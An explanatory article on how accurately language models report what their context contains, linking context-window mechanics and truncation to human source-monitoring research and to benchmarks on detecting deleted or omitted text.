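# How accurately language models report what is and is not in their own context

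## What a language model's context contains

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its answers draw on what it learned in training and on its context, the text that software gives it for the current reply. Assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make statements about their context, telling users that a file lacks something or that an answer came from a document. Some of these statements are false. People tend to treat them like remarks from a colleague who has read the file, though a model produces them quite differently.

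In an invented example, Maren, who runs an amateur choir, uploads the 300-page funding handbook of her city's arts council to an assistant. She asks whether the choir can get money for its rehearsal room. The assistant says yes, up to €4,000, because the choir has fewer than forty singers, and adds, "you told me that last week." When Maren asks when applications close, it replies, "The file does not mention a deadline." When she asks where the €4,000 came from, it says, "I took that from your document." At the end of a long afternoon, she asks for a copy of everything for the choir's treasurer. The assistant prints about two dozen messages and says, "This is our whole conversation."

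Someone with the right records could check all four claims. The records needed for each claim depend on what text the model was working from when it wrote that claim.

### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model receives text as tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Common words are usually a single token, while rare words are split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token.

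The weights are the numbers inside the model, billions of them in a large one, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. They hold its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state without reading it in the context. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so nothing Maren types on Tuesday changes the weights that produce her reply on Thursday, unless the company has trained a new version on her chats in between. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes this stored knowledge as a "frozen, lossy compression" of the training data and separates it from two other things that people also call a model's memory, the context and the logs, profiles and document collections that a product keeps outside the model.

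To write a reply, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and the process repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one request. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the window of the company's flagship models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

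The model itself does not store the conversation between requests. OpenAI calls each request "independent and stateless" in its developer guide, so chat software has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. When Maren sends her tenth message, the model also receives the first nine, or as many of them as the software includes.

The user's own words may be a small part of a language model's context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the context contains a good deal of text before the user types anything. In Anthropic's example, a session opens with 4,200 tokens of standing instructions, 680 tokens of notes from earlier sessions and 280 tokens about the user's computer, all hidden from the user's screen.

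### Role markers

All of this forms one unbroken run of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Role markers separate Maren's words from the assistant's. These are special tokens that label each stretch as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models has five roles, because it splits the system's part between general settings and the developer's instructions. Each message in that format begins with a special token, number 200006 in the model's vocabulary, followed by the name of the role. Two more special tokens mark where the message proper starts and ends.

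Software adds these labels around the user's words, and a label can be wrong. For example, a developer can write the start of the assistant's turn, known as a prefill, and let the model continue from there. The prefill appears under the assistant's label, just as the model's own words would.

### Attention and the KV cache

Attention is the operation through which earlier tokens influence the current one. In each layer of the network, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. In the standard form, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) sets out, the share that token *t* gives to token *i*, and the output for token *t*, are

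$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values and *d* is the length of a key. If "rehearsal" gets a share of 0.6, then 60% of the blend comes from its value. Models run many such operations side by side and layer upon layer. The output is a mixture of numbers with no page reference attached, so it takes an experiment to find out how well a model can still report where an ingredient came from.

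Later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so software can compute these once and store them in the KV cache. Raschka's *KV cache* gives the example of the prompt "Time flies". The model stores keys and values for both words and generates "fast" as the next token. To generate the token after that, it processes only "fast" and reuses the stored keys and values. A new request normally starts with an empty cache. A server may reuse entries stored from an earlier request, but only for an opening that matches token for token, so the cache does not carry content from one conversation into another.

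The model can usually attend to everything in its context. But the cache grows with every token, and to save memory some systems score the stored tokens for importance and discard all but the top scorers, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes. A log of the conversation may then include words that the model can no longer attend to. Even when nothing has been discarded, the model may not use every passage. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to repeated findings that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input.

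### How text enters and leaves

Retrieval means fetching outside documents, or passages from them, and placing them in the context before the model answers. A model with a search tool can start a search itself, but Anthropic's *Glossary* notes that the model "does not necessarily retrieve the data". The surrounding software often retrieves it instead.

According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, when a single document is longer than 110,000 tokens, only the first 110,000 go directly into the context. The rest goes into a search index, and the product adds passages from it that match the question. OpenAI warns that these details may change. At its estimate of 200 pages to 128,000 tokens, the cutoff falls around page 170. If Maren's handbook gives the deadline on page 240, then in a product that works this way, the date would reach the model only if the search found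 it, and some of the models run only one search per prompt.

A memory feature stores notes or past chats and inserts some of them into later contexts. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and the model writes it down; on Thursday the note is "quietly inserted" ahead of the user's first message. When the assistant says "you told me that last week," it is probably relying on such a note. Its context contains a line about the size of the choir but may not contain last week's conversation.

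Truncation removes text, often the oldest, from the context to make room. OpenAI returns an error by default when a conversation is too long, but developers can choose an "auto" setting that drops the oldest items instead. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that cuts documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits, so the missing text can come from anywhere in a file.

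Compaction replaces older text with a shorter summary, usually written by a model. An example in Anthropic's *Context editing* reduces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand, and the model then continues from the summary "as if it were the original conversation history". If that happened during Maren's afternoon, the context may contain only a paragraph about her first hour, and the two dozen messages the assistant printed are only those that came after the summary.

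Software does most of this work, and it can do so without notifying the model. Anthropic's tool for clearing old search results and file contents does leave a placeholder for each item it removes, and Anthropic's *Context windows* describes models that receive a running count of the tokens they have left. But dropping the oldest messages leaves no mark unless somebody adds one. The user may not notice either. Anthropic's server-side clearing edits the prompt just before it reaches the model, while the user's application keeps the full history, so Maren could scroll up to a search result that the model no longer has.

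### Context reports

A context report is any statement a model makes about what its context contains, lacks or once contained, or about where something in the context came from. These statements differ widely in what would make them true.

| Kind of report | Example | True if |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Your handbook has a chapter on rehearsal rooms." | The chapter is in the text the model has |
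| Absence | "The file does not mention a deadline." | No part of the file gives one |
| Authorship | "You wrote that the choir has 34 singers." | The user wrote it, rather than the assistant or a tool |
| Origin of an answer | "I took that from your document." | The answer depended on the document |
| Past contents | "This is our whole conversation." | Nothing has dropped out since the first message |
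| Past actions | "I searched the file before answering." | The software ran that search |

Real sentences mix these kinds of claims. "You told me that last week" makes one claim about authorship and another about past contents, and either can be true without the other. For example, Maren may have given the number this morning, or the note may record the assistant's own guess.

The claim that the file contains no deadline has a different problem, because it covers the whole file and the model may have only part of it. "I find no deadline in the passages I have" would be true even if there were a deadline on page 240, outside those passages.

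Source reports, which say where an answer came from, are the hardest to check by reading the context. Finding €4,000 in the handbook does not show that the model got the figure there, since an earlier edition may have been in the training data and the model might have given the same answer without the file. A tester would have to change the figure in the handbook to €3,500, ask again, and see whether the answer changes to match.

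A model's reports about its context are much easier to score than most of what it might state about itself. The context is a finite list of tokens, and whoever runs the model can normally save it and compare it with the report. A researcher can also insert a sentence, delete one or swap two labels, and so know the right answer before asking the question. By contrast, if a model writes that it enjoys a task, there is no agreed record to check the claim against. If it gives its reasons for an answer, checking them would require understanding computations that researchers can so far trace only in part.

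The log must record the text the model received, which can differ from the transcript on the user's screen if software edited it on the way. People also can't read every item in a context. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the summary that OpenAI's servers produce as "opaque" and not meant for human readers.

### Hits, false alarms and balanced accuracy

Suppose a researcher takes 200 texts that a model wrote, alters 100 of them, and asks the model about each text whether somebody changed it. The model flags 40 of the altered texts and 10 of the unaltered ones. Its hit rate, the share of altered texts it flags, is 40%, and its false alarm rate, the share of unaltered texts it flags, is 10%. These measures are also standard in research on human memory, including studies of source monitoring, which is how people judge where a remembered item came from.

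Neither rate measures performance well alone, since a model that always answers "yes" has a perfect hit rate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Here the model correctly judges 40% of the altered texts and 90% of the unaltered ones, so its balanced accuracy is (40 + 90) / 2 = 65%. A model that always answers "yes" scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, as does one that always answers "no", so 50% is chance level whatever the proportion of altered texts in the test. Plain accuracy depends on that proportion. With 10 altered texts and 90 unaltered ones, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without detecting any alterations.

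Response bias is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the evidence. The model in the example flagged 50 texts out of 200 when half had been altered, so it leaned towards "no". Another model might flag 70 of the altered texts and 40 of the unaltered ones. Its balanced accuracy is also 65%, but it leans slightly towards "yes". A user would find it very different because it catches more altered texts but raises four times as many false alarms.

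In practice, the false alarm rate can matter more than the score indicates, because altered texts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 texts have been altered, the first model flags 20 of them but also flags 95 unaltered texts, so only about one in six of its warnings is correct.

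## How people judge where a memory came from

People also make claims about where their information came from. Deciding where it came from is called source monitoring. For example, Maren may be sure that her choir can get at most €4,000, but she has to decide whether she read the figure in the handbook, heard it from the treasurer or worked it out from last year's grant.

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an account of reality monitoring, which is how people distinguish what they perceived from what they only thought or imagined. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay expanded it into the source monitoring framework, which also covers cases where people confuse two outside sources, such as a newspaper and a friend.

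### Cues instead of labels

The framework's main claim is that a memory usually carries no label giving its origin. People infer it from whatever details come to mind. *Monitoring what is real*, a study of reality monitoring errors, groups these details into four kinds: the time and place of the event, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental work such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

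On average, memories of real events have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, and fewer traces of mental effort. But the two groups overlap. Johnson and Mitchell point out in *Source Monitoring* that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Someone who judges whether a memory is real by its vividness will therefore usually be right, but will mistake an unusually vivid dream for a real event. In Johnson and Mitchell's account, the same process produces both the right and the wrong answers.

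People make most of these judgements quickly, without deliberate thought. They can also check more slowly, by looking for further memories and reasoning about them. Maren might clearly remember the treasurer naming the figure at the October meeting, then recall that he was on holiday that week. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people are more likely to make this effort when a mistake would be serious.

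People also use plausibility to judge where a memory came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a person who decides that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they don't remember reading it there. Such guesses will often be right, because newspapers tend to print what people expect, but they will be wrong when a newspaper prints something unexpected.

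People also make the opposite error, mistaking someone else's work for their own. LibreTexts, an online textbook publisher, gives the example of George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" had almost the same melody as an earlier song by another composer. Harrison said he was unaware of the resemblance, and the judge in the copyright case ruled that he had not copied the earlier song intentionally.

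Regularly marking how they know about an event may not stop people from misjudging where a memory came from. Turkish grammar requires speakers to mark whether they witnessed a past event or know of it from hearsay or inference. *Monitoring sources of event memories* (Ünal, Pinto and colleagues, 2016) compared Turkish and English speakers. Both groups reported having seen some events that they had not seen but could infer from what was left afterwards, and their patterns of error were equivalent. Asking for the specific source of each memory did not eliminate the errors either.

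### Names that became famous overnight

A group led by the psychologist Larry Jacoby found a way to measure source errors without asking about sources. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had students read aloud 40 names of unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the names appeared once and half four times. The researchers told the students that none of these people was famous. They then mixed the 40 names with 20 new unknown names and 60 names of moderately famous people, such as the runner Roger Bannister, and asked the students which were famous. Twelve students took this test right away and another twelve a day later.

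| Names | Called famous right away | Called famous a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 64% | 55% |
| Unknown, new | 21% | 8% |
| Unknown, read once | 12% | 16% |
| Unknown, read four times | 3% | 8% |

Reading a name makes it feel familiar later, and famous names feel familiar too. On the immediate test, students could rule out a name by remembering that it had been on the list. By the next day that memory had weakened, but much of the familiarity remained. Students who remembered seeing a name on the list would have answered "not famous", so the extra false alarms must come from familiarity without memory of the source.

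The groups were small, and the rise from 12% to 16% is slight. The comparison with new names is more persuasive. After a day, students became more cautious and called far fewer new names famous, yet the share of once-read names they called famous rose.

The students might have forgotten the source by then, or they might not have tried to recall it. To find out, the researchers gave 32 other students a longer list of 150 unknown names and tested them in the same session. Those who judged only fame called 38% of the unknown names from the list famous, compared with 32% of the new unknown names. Others also had to say, after each fame judgement, whether the name had been on the list. They called 20% of the listed names and 23% of the new ones famous, so the effect disappeared. They were also more reluctant to call any name famous, but that alone would not have made the rate for listed names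 lower than the rate for new ones. Evidently, many students could have remembered the source but did not try until the task required it.

Checking where a memory came from takes attention. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had students judge whether names were famous while listening to a stream of digits for runs of three odd numbers. These students judged 28% of the unknown names they had read earlier to be famous, compared with 14% of the new ones. Students who could concentrate on the names judged 13% of the old unknown names and 18% of the new ones to be famous. A similar reversal appeared when the digits came earlier, while students were first reading the names. The researchers had to exclude eleven people who missed too many runs during the fame test, and those people's judgements looked more like those of students who could concentrate.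 Jacoby found that he could not do both tasks himself because he could not stop trying to recognise the names.

### Words that nobody read out

People can also be sure that they heard something nobody said. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a method that the psychologist James Deese published in 1959. They read six lists of twelve words to 36 students. The words on each list were all associated with one word that was not on it. For example, one list had "table", "sit", "legs", "seat" and eight more, but not "chair". After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered and were told not to guess.

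The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard and wrote down the missing word on 40% of the lists. They wrote down any other wrong word on only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing freely. On a later recognition test, they accepted 86% of the words from the lists and 84% of the missing words, but only 2% of unrelated words. They were sure 58% of the time that the missing word had been on the list.

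In a second experiment, 30 students heard sixteen lists of fifteen words each. When asked to write down a list, they included the missing word 55% of the time, at least as often as they recalled words from the middle of the list. For each word they later recognised, students also said whether they "remembered" it, with some detail of hearing it, or just "knew" it had been there. When they wrongly recognised the missing word from a list they had tried to recall, they said they remembered it 72% of the time, the same proportion as for words they had heard. Trying to recall a list also increased false recognition of its missing word, from 72% for lists followed by arithmetic to 81%.

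One explanation is that "chair" comes to mind while a person listens, and the person later mistakes the thought for something they heard, which would be a failure of reality monitoring. Another is that the associated words make the missing one easier to think of later, even though the listener never consciously thought of it while hearing the list. The high rate of "remember" answers is some evidence for the first explanation. One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to suggest a missing word, and she never wrote down any of the missing words. The researchers replaced her results with another student's.

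These rates come from lists that the researchers chose or built to produce the error. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that some produced the error far more often than others. People also form false memories without word lists. In a 1981 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people who had waited briefly in an office often remembered seeing books, though the office had none, and forgot the skull that was in it.

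### Deciding that one does not know

A model that says a file does not mention a deadline is making a claim similar to a person's "nobody told me about a deadline". Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people reach such answers in two stages. They first search memory for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they quickly answer "don't know". If they find something, they have to check whether it answers the question, so a "don't know" takes longer.

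The model makes the odd prediction that people should be slower to answer "don't know" when they have been told outright that something is unknown, because they then have something to find in memory. Glucksberg and McCloskey found this when they had people memorise simple statements, some of which said that a certain fact was unknown. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended the work to stories in six experiments. In some conditions, readers were again faster to answer "don't know" when a story left the matter out than when it stated that nobody knew. Their speed depended on how familiar the question seemed, which suggests that people can make a quick first check based on the question's wording before they search for the answer.

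Ackerman (2026), in *Its Time to Opt Out*, notes that people spend the most time on the items they are least likely to solve, and that dropping very hard items early leaves more time for the rest.

Whether a failed search is good evidence of absence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that a person once learned the thing in question, and let *h* be the probability that it would come to mind if they had. If people never "find" what they did not learn, the probability that they never learned it, given that nothing came to mind, is

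$$P(\text{never learned} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1-p}{1-hp}$$

Suppose somebody asks Maren whether the choir has ever sung in Iceland. She would almost certainly remember such a trip, so let *h* be 0.98. If she remembers none and *p* is 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 / 0.51, or about 98%, that the choir has not sung there. For a detail that she would remember only half the time, such as the colour of last year's programme, having no memory of it gives 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. To answer well, she needs to estimate how likely she would be to remember something, as well as search her memory for it.

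The answers "I don't know" and "I don't remember" also differ. *Ecological validity of don’t remember and don’t know* describes an experiment in which people studied illustrated stories and then were asked some questions about details they had never seen. The right answer to those questions was "I don't know", because "I don't remember" would have implied that the detail had been there to learn.

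### Confabulation and choice blindness

In clinical use, confabulation is a false account of one's memory or reasons, given without intent to deceive or awareness that it is false. It occurs in some patients with amnesia, for example in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that mostly follows heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which come in response to a question or memory test, from spontaneous ones, which arise unprompted. For example, a patient asked about the weekend might describe a visit that took place years ago. Patients may also act on spontaneous confabulations, for instance by dressing for a job they retired from long ago.

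In *Two Types of Confabulation* (1987), the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman found that healthy people trying to recall a story after a long delay made errors like those that patients made after a short one. He suggested that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory, and that spontaneous confabulation may require frontal lobe damage as well as amnesia. The source monitoring framework fits this division. Johnson and Mitchell link confabulation to frontal damage, and brain imaging shows activity in frontal regions when healthy people judge sources.

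Healthy people also explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Participants then received the photograph they had chosen and explained why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when later suspicions were counted. The rest of the time, most explained a preference for the face they had turned down. Some cited features that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

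The researchers found little difference between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. Explanations of the swapped photographs must have drawn at least partly on the picture in the person's hand, since a memory of the decision could not have included the earrings as a reason. A fluent and specific explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person is reporting what led to the choice, though the study does not prove that people invent all their reasons.

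People may expect others to understand their own minds better than they actually do. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026) discusses a study of 89 decisions in which adjudicators often assumed that claimants could explain their own mental processes. Some adjudicators took it as evidence of dishonesty when a claimant couldn't explain why they had left something out earlier.

### The analogy with language models

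People infer where a memory came from because their memories hold no reliable label of the source. If a model worked the same way, its source reports should fail under similar conditions. It should confuse speakers who sound alike, credit a statement to whoever would plausibly have made it, and do worse when the task does not require checking the source.

In a model's context, however, role markers serve as labels, and any message still in the context is there word for word. A person in the same position would have a full transcript that named each speaker. They would not need to judge by vividness or plausibility, and one might expect their reports to be almost perfect.

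For a model, that expectation assumes that its reports draw on the transcript. But a model writes "you told me that" the same way it writes anything else. Training may have taught it to use the role marker, but may also have taught it to rely on cues that usually go with the right answer. For example, the size of a choir is the sort of fact that a user, rather than an assistant, would supply. A model that relied on such cues would be right in most conversations and make mistakes mainly in unusual ones.

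People can have information about a memory's source and not use it, like the students who ignored their memory of the list until they had to answer a question about it. Models can fall short in a comparable way. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) found that six models identified their own words perfectly when asked immediately but made many errors when asked later in a longer conversation.

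People and models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Suppose the assistant tells Maren, "You wrote that the choir has 34 singers," when the number was the assistant's own guess. A person who made this mistake would probably have remembered the number but forgotten working it out. For a model, the guess may still be in the context under the assistant's label, and the model may have judged the source by the content instead of the label. A memory feature may have saved the guess as a note without an author. Or a developer may have pasted the guess into the user's turn, in which case the model used the label correctly but the label was wrong.

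Researchers can separate these causes more easily in a model than in a person. They can move the sentence from the assistant's turn to the user's without changing its wording, then ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model is not relying on the label. Researchers can't edit a single label in a human memory, so Jacoby's group had to infer what students remembered from their judgements of fame.

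The analogy between human memory and a model's context is weakest on forgetting. False fame depends on people's memory of the source fading faster than familiarity does, but text that stays in a model's context does not fade. If a user returns to a chat the next morning and the software resends the whole history, the model receives the same tokens as the night before. The hours have no effect, so a "delay" in an experiment on a model has to consist of intervening text.

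Removal from the context is also more complete than human forgetting. A person who has lost the details of a conversation may still feel that the topic came up. Once software cuts a message from the context, the model has no trace of it except in the remaining text, such as a later reply that refers to it. The closest parallel to false fame is when software replaces old text with a summary, which can keep a claim but drop its source. For example, the summary may keep the 34 singers but omit that the number was a guess.

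Language models also have no direct equivalent of the traces of mental effort that help people recognise their own ideas. The keys and values that a model stores for a sentence depend on the tokens and their order, so they are the same, apart from rounding, whether the model wrote the sentence or a developer inserted it at the same point. A model might still notice that it would have been unlikely to write a sentence, but it would be inferring this from the text rather than remembering whether it wrote it.

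Human memory is more like a model's weights than its context. A model can state that Paris is the capital of France without any record of which training documents it learned this from, much as most people know the fact but can't say where they learned it.

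## Saying what is present and what is missing

The assistant told Maren, "The file does not mention a deadline." Whether it was entitled to say so depends on what text it had.

Suppose Maren uploads last year's handbook along with this year's and asks what has changed. A sentence giving the deadline appears in last year's edition but not in this year's. Both editions are in the context, so the assistant can use last year's as a reference text and truthfully say that the council dropped the sentence. It can't conclude from this that the new edition gives no deadline, because the date may now be on another page.

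Now suppose she uploads only this year's handbook, all 300 pages reach the model, and the assistant can tell that it has the whole file. If no page gives a deadline, "No, the handbook gives no deadline" is correct.

A model often has only part of a file. If it has some pages of a council's handbook and finds no deadline in them, it can justify saying only "I find none in the pages I have". To justify a flat "no", it needs a complete text that covers the question. The whole handbook would show whether the handbook gives a deadline, but not whether the council has one, since the council might announce it on its website.

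Even with the complete text, the model may overlook the date, so the formula for failed searches in human memory applies here too. Let *p* be the probability that the handbook gives a deadline, say 0.9, since funding handbooks usually do. Let *h* be the probability that the model would find the deadline if there were one. If the model has every page and finds such dates 95% of the time, *h* is 0.95. If it then finds no deadline, the probability that the handbook gives none is 0.1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or 69%. If the model has only 170 of the 300 pages, and the date is equally likely to be on any page, *h* drops to about 0.54 and the probability to 19%.

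### Finding deleted lines

Researchers can most easily measure how reliably models notice missing text when the model is also given a reference text, because they know exactly which lines are gone. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 items were poems, lists of numbers and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Items averaged about 5,000 tokens, a small part of what these models can take in. For the poems, the prompt described a student reciting from memory who might have skipped some lines.

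The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1. Suppose somebody removes 10 lines from a poem and a model lists 12 lines as missing, of which 7 are right. Its precision, the share of listed lines that really are missing, is 7/12, or 58%. Its recall, the share of missing lines that it lists, is 7/10, or 70%. Recall is another name for the hit rate. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 7}{12 + 10} \approx 64\%$$

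A model scored on recall alone could get a perfect score by copying out the whole original, since the copy would include every missing line. If a tenth of the lines were missing, that answer would have a precision of 10% and an F1 of about 18%.

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models. They tested two of these both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 14 models.

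| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

The best average was 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on code. Mixtral did worse on the poems than it would have by copying them out in full. Yet at the same length it scored perfectly on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text. Thinking raised the average by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but added about 8,000 tokens per answer.

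Models did worse on longer poems and, more surprisingly, when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that the second effect arises because heavier deletion more often removes several lines in a row. Once a model has found the start of such a gap, it can keep listing lines from the original until it reaches one that is also in the edited version. Moving the instructions from before the documents to after them also lowered scores on poems, from 78.8% to 66.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A likely reason is that the keys and values a model computes for a document can't depend on instructions that come later.

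The models found added lines far more easily than deleted ones. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code, at the same rate as the deletions. On the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored around 99.5% with added lines, compared with 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% with deleted lines. On code, none scored below 86.2% with added lines or above 35.7% with deleted ones. Part of this difference may come from the choice of lines, since a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even without the original for comparison.

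### Why a gap is hard to detect

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from attention. Later tokens can attend to the keys of an added line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy. Its keys in the original remain, but they are the same whether or not the copy has the line. To identify the deletion, the model has to search the copy for a match and detect that there is none. Because attention weights always add up to one, a failed search still returns a blend of other tokens' values.

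To test the idea, the researchers put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A marker of ten underscores also helped, but less.

The attention account predicts these gains, but so do other explanations. The marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each deletion is, so the model only has to copy the missing line instead of comparing both texts in full. That would also help a person comparing the texts by eye. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 52% even with every gap marked, so much of its difficulty must have other causes, perhaps losing its place or failing to reproduce lines exactly. Fu and colleagues did not examine attention inside any of the models.

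Accuracy may also depend on how many comparisons a task requires. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify tasks by how fast the number of checks needed grows with the length of the text. If two copies are in the same order, one pass through them is enough. If the paragraphs are shuffled, any paragraph might match any other, so comparing two sets of 100 can take 10,000 checks. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks. As the test texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the number of checks grows in step with the text, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where it grows faster. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with missing text, but the averages suggest that comparing two editions of a handbook gets much harder if the council has also rearranged the chapters.

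### Results on later models

The AbsenceBench scores are from 2025, and some later scores are far higher. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write its own code for running the benchmark, then used that code to test Claude 4 Sonnet on 3,278 items. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, which shows that a model can do the task even though a gap has no keys to attend to.

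The agent's code ran the test and scored the answers. The researchers describe no program that compared the two versions of a document, so this result does not show a model solving the task by writing one. Fu and colleagues point out that such a program would be simple to write. An assistant that can run code could use one to compare two editions of a handbook, as long as it has both files in full and the unchanged passages match word for word.

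The near-perfect scores also depended on how the researchers ran the test. In the first full run, F1 over all items together was 71% with the original benchmark's prompts and 59% with prompts based on the agent's description of the task. Benjelloun and colleagues found that the model had stopped following the instructions on long prompts. They reran the test in batches of 80 rows, checked that the answers were complete and in order, and repeated some batches. The scores then rose to 96% and 92%.

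On code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet still scored only 45% with the original prompts and 23% with the other prompts. With the original prompts, it listed 99.9% of the missing lines. But it listed an average of 13 lines per item when fewer than four were missing, so most of the lines it listed were in the copy.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on contracts, code changes and school maths problems. They describe detection of deleted lines as still "far from ceiling". On code changes, these three models found nearly all the added lines. Tong and colleagues wrote the added lines in the style of the surrounding text, so additions are less likely to be easier to find only because they look out of place.

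Tong and colleagues also inserted stray spaces inside words, as often happens in poor scans. Scores generally fell as the spaces increased, then partly recovered once nearly every letter stood alone. They suggest that models match whole words in clean text and single letters in fully broken text, and that neither method works well on partly broken text. If so, an assistant may miss more differences between two editions when one is a bad scan.

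### Judges that overlook omissions

People usually care less about exact lines than about whether a text leaves out something important. Maren might ask the assistant whether its one-page summary for the treasurer omits anything she needs from the handbook. The assistant can again see the handbook for reference, but the summary rewords everything and leaves out most of the handbook on purpose.

A similar problem arises in medicine, where programs called AI scribes draft clinical notes from consultations and a second model, called a judge, can check each note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes to test such judges. One note in each pair was intact, and the other had a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a removed fact, and in the other 202 it was something added or altered.

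They tried eight judge designs, which varied in whether the instructions mentioned missing content, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each design, they measured how often the flawed note scored below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

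Detecting omissions is harder in real use, because a judge sees a single note without an intact version to compare it with. The design that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes that had one, but also 32% of the intact notes. Rewording the prompt, optimising it with software and taking votes mostly changed how readily the judges flagged any note, and did not make them usefully better at telling the two kinds apart.

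Performance improved when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, instead of being asked whether anything was missing. A question such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" gives the model something specific to look for. A version that used separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. For omissions that the benchmark rates as critical, the single prompt's detection rate was 58.9%, according to a companion study, *One note in three* (2026). Both methods failed when the note restated the removed fact elsewhere, for example when an examination finding was missing from its own section but the conclusion still referred to it.

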